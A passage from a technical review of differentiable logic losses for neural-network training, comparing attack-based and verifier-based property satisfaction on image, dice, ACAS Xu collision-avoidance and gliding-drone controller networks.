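| Classification, MNIST: QLL | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | −0.1 | 30.0 | −8.2 |
| Clothing/footwear: DL2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 38.0 | 36.6 | −5.8 |
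| Clothing/footwear: STL | 99.9 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 43.6 | 35.0 | −4.6 |
| Clothing/footwear: QLL | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 12.0 | −0.2 |
| Not both, dice: DL2 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 30.9 | 4.4 | 47.1 |
| Not both, dice: STL | 99.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 23.0 |
| Not both, dice: QLL | 100.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Exactly one, dice: DL2 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 55.9 | 6.5 | 24.4 |
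| Exactly one, dice: STL | 97.4 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | −2.9 | 4.4 | 29.7 |
| Exactly one, dice: QLL | 95.9 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 29.1 |

The weak attack accounts for about half of the 75.8-point gap for DL2 on the MNIST threshold property, and for nearly all of the gap for Gödel logic. For QLL on the digit and clothing datasets, the choice of attack makes no difference, and the verifier's "unknown" results account for the whole gap.

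Scores vary widely between runs, especially for DL2, whose score under its own attack on MNIST classification robustness has a standard deviation of 34 points. The attacks also covered the full test set, while the verifier, Marabou, checked only a subset of about 100 digits or items of clothing. The choice of images could therefore account for a difference of up to about ten points in either direction, and averaging over the five runs does not remove it because they all use the same subset.

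That may explain most of the small remainders, but −13.7 for DL2 is harder to attribute to sampling. A negative remainder means that Marabou refuted fewer images than the QLL attack did, probably because it timed out on some images with easily found counterexamples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that verifiers often run a quick attack before the slower search. Running the QLL attack first would have turned some of these timeouts into refutations. Because Marabou can miss violations that the attack finds, a positive remainder is only a minimum for the number of violations that Marabou found and the attack missed.

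### The dice are different

On the dice dataset, Marabou left few results unknown, and the published rates are consistent with a check of all 68 test pictures. Even so, the share of pictures that passed the attack was 23 to 47 points higher than the share that passed the verifier. For the "not both" property, Marabou found counterexamples for 27.9% of pictures on the QLL networks, while the QLL attack found them for only 4.7%.

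The soft "or" could lead the attack to an allowed prediction instead of a violation. For example, each pair below gives how far the scores for two opposite faces lie above the cut-offs for predicting them. At (0.05, 0.05), the network predicts both faces, which violates the property. At (0.3, −0.01), it predicts only the first, which is allowed. QLL with $p=5$ gives a loss of −0.09 to the violation and −0.05 to the allowed prediction, so an attack that maximises this loss selects the allowed one.

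This cannot be the only cause, because STL's own attack leaves a gap of the same size on STL's networks. Plainly trained networks also show a gap, with Marabou refuting 82.0% of their pictures and the QLL attack breaking 43.5%. Nothing in plain training would make violations harder for an attack to find. A small difference between the condition scored in the attack test and the one given to Marabou would also produce such a gap, and the published figures do not rule that out.

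In two other dice experiments by the same group, the attack and the verifier agree much more closely for plain training. On the 2025 poster, Flinkow and colleagues report that 8.7% of pictures passed the attack with plain training and 37.7% with DL2, while Marabou proved nothing for either method. The DL2 network had satisfied the rule at every random point they tried.

Flinkow and Monahan's March 2026 workshop slides, *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, report a newer experiment with the same rule. With plain training, 5.9% of pictures passed the attack, and Marabou proved the rule for none at a radius of 16/255. With DL2, 98.5% satisfied the rule at random points and 29.4% passed the attack, but Marabou proved it for only one picture out of 68. With Flinkow and Monahan's own smooth logic, every picture passed the random test and the attack. Marabou proved the rule for 62 of them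 and left five unknown, so it must have refuted the remaining one, even though that picture had passed the attack. Accuracy with this logic was 78.9%, against 85.8% for plain training. The slides do not give the attack's radius, but it must be larger than 4/255, because Marabou proved the rule for 51.5% of the DL2 pictures at 4/255, only 29.4% passed the attack, and no attack can succeed where a valid proof exists.

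### An attack with no slope to follow

The MNIST threshold property, with a minimum score of 0.7 and a radius of 0.1, gives the cleanest comparison of DL2 and QLL. DL2's loss, $\max(0.7-f(x)_c,\,0)$, and QLL's, $0.7-f(x)_c$, are identical wherever the property fails. Where it holds, DL2's loss stays at zero, while QLL's keeps falling as the score $f(x)_c$ rises.

Suppose the true class scores 1.0 on the original image, and the score drops by the same small amount for every pixel that moves in the harmful direction. If moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.5, the worst corner of the cube violates the property by 0.2. Testing random points will not reveal this violation, since their scores stay within a few hundredths of 1.0.

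Now let an attack start from the image and move each pixel by at most 0.02 per step:

| Step | Score, DL2 attack | DL2 loss | Score, QLL attack | QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The DL2 attack moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The loss is zero at the starting point and at every nearby point, so no direction raises it and the attack never moves, however many steps it is given. The QLL loss has the same nonzero slope at every point, and the QLL attack reaches the violation in five steps.

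An attack on a flat loss amounts to testing its starting points, and the results are consistent with this. DL2's networks for this property score 100.0% both at random points and under DL2's own attack. Fuzzy implications go flat in the same way as DL2's comparisons. On MNIST classification robustness, networks trained with the four fuzzy logics score between 94.6% and 95.3% at random points, and only 0.6 to 2.3 points lower under their own attacks.

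Training uses the same attack, so the flat loss causes problems there too. In the example, the DL2 attack returns the original image with a loss of zero. The logic term then has no gradient, so the weights change only to reduce the prediction loss, and the violation in the corner remains. The rule that rescales the logic loss doesn't help, because zero times any factor is still zero. For QLL, by contrast, the same rule keeps the logic term's gradient half as long as the prediction term's, even when every attacked point already satisfies the property.

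Suppose next that training has lifted the corner's score to 0.71, so the property holds throughout the cube. DL2 would stop raising the score even if its attack reached the corner, but QLL would continue to 0.75 or 0.8. A verifier whose lower bound on the score is 0.05 too low cannot prove the property at 0.71, where its bound is 0.66, but it can at 0.8, where its bound is 0.75. A wider margin may therefore turn some unknowns into proofs, though unstable ReLUs also affect how many queries run out of time.

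The softplus comparison in Flinkow and Monahan's smooth logic falls between the two. Its slope is 0.43 when a comparison holds by 0.3 and 0.007 when it holds by 5. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel can, in principle, use either slope. Training also uses the gradient's size, so it does little to strengthen comparisons that already hold by a wide margin.

### How much the range of the loss explains

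Flinkow and colleagues use the threshold property to isolate the effect of the loss's range, since only the part below zero distinguishes DL2 from STL and QLL. They suggest that the verified rates are better because the wider range matches the cross-entropy loss better and the gradients do not vanish.

The experiment does not separate these, or the two effects of vanishing gradients. DL2 may do badly because its attack misses violations during training, or because its loss stops widening the margin. Training with DL2's loss on inputs found by the QLL attack would distinguish the two effects. If verified rates stayed near 24%, the failure to widen the margin would be the more likely cause. The shortcut of raising all ten scores together is another possible cause.

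STL's loss still slopes below zero, where the property holds, but that is not enough to make its attack strong. On clothing/footwear, networks trained with STL score 99.9% at random points and 99.8% under STL's own attack, so the attack found hardly any more violations than random sampling did. The QLL attack lowered their score to 56.2%.

STL's weak attack on this property remains unexplained. Its gradients occasionally have the wrong sign, but those gradients look too small to be the cause, at least in simple cases. With the setting of 5 and two comparisons that hold by 0.5 and 1, the conjunction's slope is 1.06 for the weaker comparison and −0.03 for the stronger. An attack that follows those slopes should mostly target the weaker one.

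The study also claims that QLL training consistently narrows the gap between attack and proof. This holds against DL2 and the fuzzy logics, but not against STL on the dice, where the gap for "exactly one" is 36.8 points with QLL and 31.2 with STL. Much of the improvement elsewhere comes from the attack rather than the training. Attacking the DL2-trained clothing/footwear networks with the QLL loss, without retraining them, cuts their gap from 68.8 points to 30.8.

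This affects every satisfaction figure that the earlier studies measured by attack. If the attack used a logic's own loss, a high score may only reflect that the loss went flat, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. At a minimum, comparing logics requires using the same attack for all of them, with a loss that still has a nonzero gradient when the property holds.

### True at a point, unproved over the cube

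Soundness does not prevent this failure, because it applies to only one input at a time. In the example above, the DL2 loss is exactly zero on the original image, where the score is at least 0.7, but the property is false in the corner.

Extending a result from one input to the whole cube requires a limit on how fast the score can fall. In the example, the score falls by at most 5 per unit of pixel change, so a score 0.3 above the threshold guarantees the property only within a radius of 0.3/5 = 0.06, short of the cube's radius of 0.1. Covering the cube with cubes of radius 0.06 takes two along each of the 784 dimensions, or $2^{784}$ in total, while an attack with 20 steps from each of two starting points checks about 40 inputs. For a real network, the limit is also not known in advance, and computing a useful one is much of a verifier's work.

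Capucci and colleagues criticise DL2's guarantee because it requires the loss to be exactly zero, which they say never happens in practice. For the threshold property, however, DL2's networks passed their own attack on 100.0% of test images, so the loss was exactly zero at almost all the inputs the attack returned. Marabou still refuted the property for 46.6% of the images it checked, so zero loss at the attacked points did not ensure that the property held.

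Capucci and colleagues make a second, stronger objection. A guarantee about exact zeros does not explain why lowering the loss should improve satisfaction, although experiments show that it often does. QLL's value is more informative, since −0.3 at an input means a larger margin than −0.01. But Flinkow and colleagues still have no bound that links the loss to a proof over the cube, and they suspect that such a bound would require extending QLL with quantifiers such as "for all".

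### When attacks and verifiers nearly agree

The gap can be smaller than DL2's. On small adversarially trained networks, the best attacks and verifiers now often give results within a percentage point or two of each other. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, a method that uses information from one branch of the search to rule out others, and tests it on seven such benchmark networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) adds a step that shrinks the input region during the search and tests it on the same seven networks.

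The table gives the share of images that pass the attack, the lowest verified rate in the BICCOS comparison and the highest in either paper, all in percent. The radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Passes the attack | Lowest verified rate | Highest verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 35.5 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
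| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 33.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 62.0 |

On the MNIST network, the gap between attack and proof is 41 points with the weakest verifier and half a point with the best. Almost every image that survived the attack therefore had the property, but the weaker verifiers failed to prove it. The same may be true of many of the unknowns in the 2026 study, where Marabou had 30 seconds per query, while most of the tools in this comparison had 200 seconds per image.

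On CNN-B-Adv, the gap between the share of images that survive attack and the share that are verified remains above ten points. The verified share also varies between runs, with BICCOS proving 54.5% in its own paper and 51.0% when *Clip-and-Verify* repeated the test. The gap is wider for larger networks. *Clip-and-Verify* verifies 65.5% on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, against an upper limit of 84.0%, and 61.0% on small vision transformers, against a limit of 100%. The transformers' limit is 100% only because of how the benchmark's proposers selected the images.

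Whether a network passes also depends on the kind of verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that complete verifiers often find networks trained on PGD examples robust, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures perturbations by Euclidean distance, which limits the total change instead of each pixel's. On a small adversarially trained MNIST network, its new method certifies nearly as many images as survive the attack. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it certifies more than three times as many images as BICCOS, the method that nearly closed the gap when the limit was per pixel.

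Even when an attack finds a violation, it may miss the worst one. *E-Globe* (2026) compares PGD with a slower search for the lowest lead that the true class can have within the region. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 cases, PGD's estimates were often more than 0.2 away from the optimum, while the slower search came within 0.005. This hardly matters for a satisfaction rate, because a violation of any size counts. It may matter for training, because the logic loss is supposed to measure the worst input and PGD can return a much milder one.

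An attack can also miss violations altogether, as Zhou and colleagues showed by building networks with planted counterexamples. For each chosen image, they drew a random target near the edge of the cube and trained the network to misclassify that one input, while adversarial training made it robust everywhere else. They kept the wrong class's lead at the target small, because a large lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. After they discarded every case that a stronger attack could break, 26 networks contained 206 counterexamples that the attacks had missed.

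This was difficult because training on each new attack tended to undo the robustness to earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues had to keep attacks from several recent rounds in the training set. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore unlikely to hide many counterexamples this well by accident. When training uses a flat logic loss, however, the attack is so weak that it can miss violations that aren't hidden.

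The hidden counterexamples also test the verifiers, since any claimed proof for those images must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the verifier used for all the logic-loss results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) adopted the benchmark. In every row of the 2026 study's first table, fewer images have a proof than survive the strong QLL attack, which is consistent with Marabou's proofs being correct. This is only a partial check, because averages could hide contradictions on individual images. Comparing the results image by image would be a better test.

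## ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Every proof described so far covers a small cube around one image, but engineers who build controllers want guarantees about whole classes of situations. The standard test case for such guarantees is a family of networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Cordeiro and colleagues call these networks the oldest benchmark in neural network verification.

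ACAS Xu seems well suited to logic losses because its networks have five inputs instead of 784, and half of its properties need an "or". But Flinkow and colleagues (2026) mention it only as motivation. Most of the results come from teams that wanted to repair faulty networks, and one of those teams tried DL2 for comparison.

### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu tells a drone how to steer when another aircraft, the intruder, is near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, but networks that approximate it need less than 3 MB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

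Each network takes five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, $\rho$, in feet
- the direction of the intruder, $\theta$, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's own heading, $\psi$, also relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed, $v_{\text{own}}$, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, $v_{\text{int}}$

Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in an image classifier the highest score usually marks the predicted class.

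The choice of network depends on two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The advisory has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds. This gives 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. $N_{2,9}$ is the network for the second advisory (weak left) and the ninth time (100 seconds).

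### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou. "COC" stands for clear of conflict.

| Property | Networks | Encounter | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 45 | intruder distant and much slower | COC scores at most 1,500 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | same as property 1 | COC does not have the highest score | violated on 35, holds on 1 |
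| 3 | 42 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | COC is not the best advisory | holds on all |
| 4 | 42 | intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone flies | COC is not the best advisory | holds on all |
| 5 | $N_{1,1}$ | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right is best | holds |
| 6 | $N_{1,1}$ | intruder sufficiently far away | COC is best | holds |
| 7 | $N_{1,9}$ | large vertical separation | neither strong turn is best | timeout |
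| 8 | $N_{2,9}$ | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left is best | violated |
| 9 | $N_{3,3}$ | intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | strong left is best | holds |
| 10 | $N_{4,5}$ | intruder far away | COC is best | holds |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property, though property 1 alone took more than four and a half days of computing. Each result is a yes-or-no answer about a network, so a success rate on ACAS Xu is a percentage of networks, whereas verified satisfaction on MNIST is a percentage of images.

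The two violated properties differ in importance. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. The violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" low even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 has still become the usual target for repair because so many networks violate it. A high repair rate on property 2 is useful for evaluating a training method, but it is weak evidence that the aircraft is safer.

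### Property 2 as a loss

Property 2 applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 km), the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The two angles are free:

$$\rho\ge 55947.691,\; v_{\text{own}}\ge 1145,\; v_{\text{int}}\le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{WL}} \,\vee\, y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{WR}} \,\vee\, y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{SL}} \,\vee\, y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{SR}}$$

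The left side describes a box, a region with separate limits for each input. The right side requires at least one turn to score higher than "clear of conflict", so "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice.

The property concerns slow intruders, so the limit of 60 feet per second is an upper bound. In their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues print the inequality correctly but then list 60 as a lower bound and leave the upper bounds at their maximum. The resulting input box includes every intruder faster than 60 feet per second and excludes the slower ones. They did not train on ACAS Xu, so the error doesn't affect their results, but anyone who copied the box into a training program would train on the wrong encounters.

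Now suppose that at some input "clear of conflict" exceeds the other four scores by 0.01, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.04. All four comparisons fail, so the property fails. DL2 multiplies the four violations:

$$0.01\times 0.02\times 0.005\times 0.04 = 4\times 10^{-8}$$

A minimum gives 0.005, the amount by which the network would have to change to satisfy the easiest comparison. The gradients differ just as much, since lowering the score of "clear of conflict" reduces the minimum at a rate of 1 but reduces DL2's product at a rate of $1.5\times10^{-5}$, about 67,000 times more slowly. With a typical weight $\lambda$, the gradient of the prediction loss would be far larger than the product's.

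Raising $\lambda$ does not solve the problem, because the product of four violations grows with the fourth power of their size. If all four violations were a hundred times larger, DL2's loss would be 4 and its rate 15. A weight large enough for the small violations would make the large ones overwhelm everything else. Rescaling the logic loss at every step, as Flinkow and colleagues did in 2026, should help, because the gradient is tiny but not zero. The gradient's direction is also reasonable, since the comparison closest to being true gets 53% of the signal.

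Rescaling cannot help where the loss is exactly zero. The MNIST threshold property had the same flat-loss problem, but it is worse here because the four comparisons are joined by "or", so DL2's loss is zero wherever any one of them holds.

QLL's "or" understates the violation here, as it did on the dice. With $p=5$ it gives −0.26, which is on the "true" side, although all four comparisons fail. The gradient stays large, however, so training would still push the network toward satisfying the constraint.

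### Accuracy without the training data

The training data for the original networks are not public, so Flinkow and colleagues chose a gliding drone for their controller experiment. Other studies replace the missing data with random inputs labelled with the original network's output. *ART*, discussed below, used 10,000 such points for training and 5,000 for testing. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) builds its training and validation sets the same way for 34 networks that violate property 2.

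"Accuracy" on ACAS Xu therefore means agreement with the original network, even where that network is wrong. The original scores 100% by definition, and a repaired network loses accuracy when it corrects a wrong advisory.

Random test points also rarely fall in the box for property 2. If the inputs range as widely as property 7 allows, the box covers about 8% of the distance range and 5% of each speed range, so it contains roughly one point in 5,000. A test set of 5,000 points would have about one point inside the box, so the accuracy figures measure side effects elsewhere and almost nothing inside it.

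### ART: training on a bound

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained ACAS Xu networks with ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), a method in which a loss of zero proves that the network satisfies its specified properties.

Lin and colleagues' loss starts much as a differentiable logic does, by turning a formula into a number, though they do not present it as one. For each comparison, it measures how far the output is from satisfying it, with zero for a comparison that holds. It takes the maximum of the parts for "and" and the minimum for "or". The comparisons resemble those in DL2, and the connectives resemble those in Gödel logic.

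A logic loss measures the violation at the worst input that an attack finds. ART instead uses abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis, to compute a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on a region. Its loss is the worst violation anywhere in that set. In the notation used earlier, training with ART lowers the upper bound $u$ instead of $v_{\text{attack}}$.

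Their small worked example shows why this needs a further step. A car's radar gives an object's speed $v$ and direction $\theta$, and a network with two ReLUs scores two actions:

$$q_1=\max(0,\,v+0.5\theta),\quad q_2=\max(0,\,v-\theta),\quad y_{\text{report}}=q_1-q_2,\quad y_{\text{ignore}}=0.5\,q_1+q_2$$

In this example, the output with the higher score is the network's decision, which must be "report" for all $v$ from 0 to 5 and $\theta$ from 0.5 to 2.5. The worst violation is 6.375, at $v=5$ and $\theta=0.5$. Computing a separate interval for each unit gives $y_{\text{report}}\ge -4.25$ and $y_{\text{ignore}}\le 7.625$, so the bound on the violation is 11.875, nearly twice the true value. Training on this bound would partly penalize the network for violations that do not exist.

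ART therefore splits the region. Halving both ranges gives four smaller boxes, and the largest bound among them is 9.125, even though no weight has changed. The program alternates between adjusting the weights and splitting the boxes with the largest losses. In the example, the largest loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes. Since the boxes cover the region and each has a zero bound, the property holds throughout the region.

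For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used a tighter bounding method than intervals and split the regions into as many as 5,000 boxes before training. They required each network to satisfy all the properties that apply to it, and separated the 36 networks with known violations from the nine without.

| Starting networks | Splitting during training | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
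| 36 unsafe | yes | 36 | 96.10% | 90.38–98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | no | 34 | 94.45% | 87.88–98.22% |
| 9 already safe | yes | 9 | 96.25% | 93.82–99.92% |
| 9 already safe | no | 8 | 94.29% | 86.32–99.92% |

No separate verifier was needed, and training took an average of 69 seconds per network. On a second dataset, on predicting whether two vehicles will collide, ART proved 481 of 500 properties, compared with 328 for the original network, but accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%.

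The nine networks that were already safe lost 3.75 points on average, almost as much as the 3.9 points that the unsafe ones lost. Correcting unsafe behaviour therefore seems to add little to the drop, most of which probably comes from retraining on 10,000 random points and from making the bounds tight enough for a proof.

ART's loss did not reach zero on the vehicle dataset. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) warn in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that this kind of training may not converge, in which case it cannot guarantee safety.

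Their own method shows that a network can satisfy property 2 without losing accuracy. They add a final layer that checks the scores at run time and reorders them if they break a property. The layer keeps the network's top-ranked advisory whenever a permitted order allows it. Property 2 restricts only which advisory comes last, so a network could satisfy it everywhere without changing any of its advice. The layer handles nine of the ten properties, leaving out property 1 because it limits the size of a score instead of the order. It adds less than a millisecond per decision. Because the layer corrects the network's output, it doesn't show whether training can make a network satisfy a property.

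### The same loss at single points

Lin and colleagues also ran a comparison directly relevant to logic losses. They evaluated the same distance functions at individual inputs, using eight networks that together cover all ten properties. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the regions in the properties. The other used counterexamples from an external verifier and stopped after 20 passes through the data, when progress had stopped.

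Both versions failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. Even with only five inputs, sampling is no substitute for a proof, because 5,000 points in five dimensions amount to between five and six values per input, which leaves plenty of room for violations between the points.

This comparison is the closest to a controlled test of bounds against points, because both versions translated the formula the same way. It doesn't quite test training with a logic loss as described earlier, because neither version ran a new gradient-based attack at every step. A good attack would find worse points than random sampling and keep finding new ones as the weights changed.

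### Repair by counterexample, and DL2's three successes

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, came closer to that set-up. Their tool starts from a finished network and repeats a cycle:

1. A global optimiser searches the whole region for the input with the worst violation.
2. The program retrains the network with its original loss plus a penalty for each counterexample found so far. If a counterexample survives, its penalty weight doubles.
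3. When the search finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN tries to prove the property. If ERAN finds a violation that the search missed, the cycle resumes.

The penalty also comes from the formula. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues define a satisfaction function that takes the minimum over "and" and the maximum over "or", and is negative exactly when the property fails. It gives −0.005 for the example above, so the penalty is 0.005 times the weight. This function with its sign reversed is QLL in the limit of infinite $p$, the hard-maximum logic that the 2026 study left out. Training clips the function at zero, so the penalty disappears once an input is no longer a counterexample. The search uses the unclipped function, so unlike DL2's attack, it can distinguish a narrow margin from a wide one where the property holds.

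The experiments covered 36 combinations of network and property: 33 networks with property 2, one with property 7, one with property 8, and one with five properties at once. The comparison methods were DL2, with five logic-loss weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and two methods that use no logic loss. One of these, nRepair, sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. The other, minimal modification, uses Marabou to change the network's weights directly. Every method had three hours per case, and ERAN checked the final networks.

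| Method | Proved | Failed | Unknown | Timeout | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | 10,832 s |

DL2, a differentiable logic, has been tested with full verification on ACAS Xu and did badly, succeeding in only 3 of 36 repairs (8%). None of the verification results were unknown. The accuracy figures cover only successful repairs, and the three networks DL2 repaired had accuracies of 89.5%, 93.4% and 96.0%.

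All the successes in the table are for property 2, and no method repaired property 7, property 8 or the combination. ART's 36 networks include those for properties 7 and 8, so training on bounds succeeded where repair by counterexample did not, though ART lost more accuracy than SpecRepair.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute DL2's failure to its implementation, which has cross-entropy built in as the prediction loss and no stopping rule beyond a large number of iterations. Cross-entropy can't fully explain the failure, because DL2 repaired no networks when they replaced it with a loss suited to the task. DL2 may also have failed because it multiplies four small violations together, or because its loss is flat wherever one comparison holds. Violations of property 2 do seem to be typically small, since Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had to enlarge them tenfold to make them visible in a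 plot of the satisfaction function. But SpecRepair differs from DL2 in its search, connectives, growing weights and stopping rule, and the experiment changed all four together. The researchers were also comparing their own tool with its rivals.

Results were mixed in their image experiments, where each of 100 cases required classification robustness around a single image, at a radius of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair repaired 88, but median accuracy was lower with DL2 (61.8%) than with SpecRepair (69.6%). On an MNIST network that had already had certified training, DL2 repaired 10 cases and SpecRepair repaired all 100.

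Classification robustness uses only "and", which DL2 translates as a sum. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore consistent with the idea that the product causes the poor results on ACAS Xu, but the MNIST result is not. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suspect that DL2's search for counterexamples works poorly on a network trained to resist attacks.

None of these studies trained an ACAS Xu network with QLL, STL or a fuzzy logic and then verified it. The substitute data are easy to generate, and verifiers can settle nearly all the properties. A first experiment could keep DL2's attack and training procedure and replace only the product it uses for "or" with a minimum. If the number of verified networks stayed near 3 in 36, the "or" would not be the main problem. Running the same procedure with an unclipped loss would then test whether the flat regions are the main problem.

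## A gliding-drone controller

In their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues replaced ACAS Xu with a gliding drone that imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Such gliders might one day carry weather or pollution sensors. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues designed the case study and verified some of the networks in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025). They modelled the drone as a plate seven centimetres long that weighs about a third of a gram. The controller steers by shifting the drone's centre of mass by less than a millimetre. It tries to follow the line $y=-x$, dropping one metre for every metre it moves forward.

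The network takes six inputs:

- the drone's speed along the plate, 0.97 to 3.49 m/s
- its speed perpendicular to the plate, $v_\perp$, −0.61 to −0.04 m/s
- how fast it is pitching, $\omega$, −0.36 to 0.05 radians per second
- its pitch angle, $\theta$, −0.97 to −0.07 radians
- its horizontal position, $x$, 0.48 to 41.71 m
- its height, $y$, −41.68 to 4.20 m

The single output $f$ is the position of the centre of mass as a fraction of the plate's length, and it ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. Values above 0.187 pitch the drone down and values below 0.187 pitch it up. Kessler and colleagues took the training data from nine simulated flights under a conventional feedback controller, and the network learns to copy that controller's output. The framework paper's network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 ReLUs.

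Flinkow and colleagues trained for four properties. Each property refers to a data point $\mathbf x_0$, whose horizontal position is $x_0$, and must hold for every input $\mathbf x$ that meets its condition.

| Property | Condition on the input | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | $y\ge 2-x_0$ | $f(\mathbf x)\ge 0.187$ |
| Near the line at a moderate pitch: stay in the middle | $-2-x_0\le y\le 2-x_0$ and $-0.786\le\theta\le-0.747$ | $0.184\le f(\mathbf x)\le 0.19$ |
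| Fast dive just above the line: pitch up | $-x_0\le y\le 2-x_0$, $\omega\le-0.12$ and $v_\perp\le-0.3$ | $f(\mathbf x)\le 0.187$ |
| Lipschitz near the line | $-2-x_0\le y\le 2-x_0$ | $\lvert f(\mathbf x_0)-f(\mathbf x)\rvert\le 0.3\,\lVert\mathbf x_0-\mathbf x\rVert$ |

The framework paper applies the last limit of the fast-dive property to the speed along the plate. That speed is never negative, so no input would meet the condition. This is probably a misprint, so the table follows Kessler and colleagues instead.

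A controller that always outputs 0.187 satisfies all four properties everywhere but does not steer at all, so the prediction error matters here too.

### Turning a precondition into a box

The differentiable logic translates only the requirement on the output. The condition on the input becomes a box, with one lower and one upper limit per input. The program starts with each input's full range and narrows it wherever the condition sets a limit. For the near-the-line property at $x_0=20$, height runs from −22 to −18 m and pitch from −0.786 to −0.747, while the other four inputs keep their full ranges.

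Flinkow and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps from each of 80 starting points. It works as it does on images, except that each input has its own limits. The range of horizontal position is about a hundred times as wide as that of pitching speed, so a step size that suits one can be too large or too small for the other. Kessler and colleagues therefore rescaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 for their own adversarial training.

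*A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) also allows "or" and "not" in a condition. These correspond to the union and complement of boxes, which usually aren't boxes themselves. The paper's software represents a condition by a single pair of limits per input, which is enough for the drone because its conditions use only "and".

The target line is harder to express with a box. "At least 2 m above the line" means $y\ge 2-x$, so the limit on height depends on another input, and the region has a sloping edge, which a box cannot have. All of the properties in the table refer to the line, so none of them fits into a box in its originally intended form. Flinkow and colleagues replaced the drone's position $x$ with the data point's position $x_0$, which makes the limit constant but leaves $x$ free to vary.

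The resulting boxes contain situations that the properties were not meant to cover. At $x_0=20$, the far-above box includes a drone at $x=1$ and $y=-17$. That drone is 16 m *below* the line, and the logic loss trains the network to pitch it down further. The near-the-line box includes a drone 23 m above the line.

The far-above box gets larger for data points farther along the flight. At $x_0=41.71$ it covers 96% of the height range, so a network that satisfies the property there has to pitch the drone down almost everywhere. The published rule does not call for restricting $x$ as well. Unless the released code does so, this training requires far more than the original property and conflicts with sensible steering below the line.

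### Results under attack

Each cell lists the prediction error, satisfaction at random points and satisfaction under attack. The prediction error is the root mean square error as a percentage of the output range, which is 0.012 wide.

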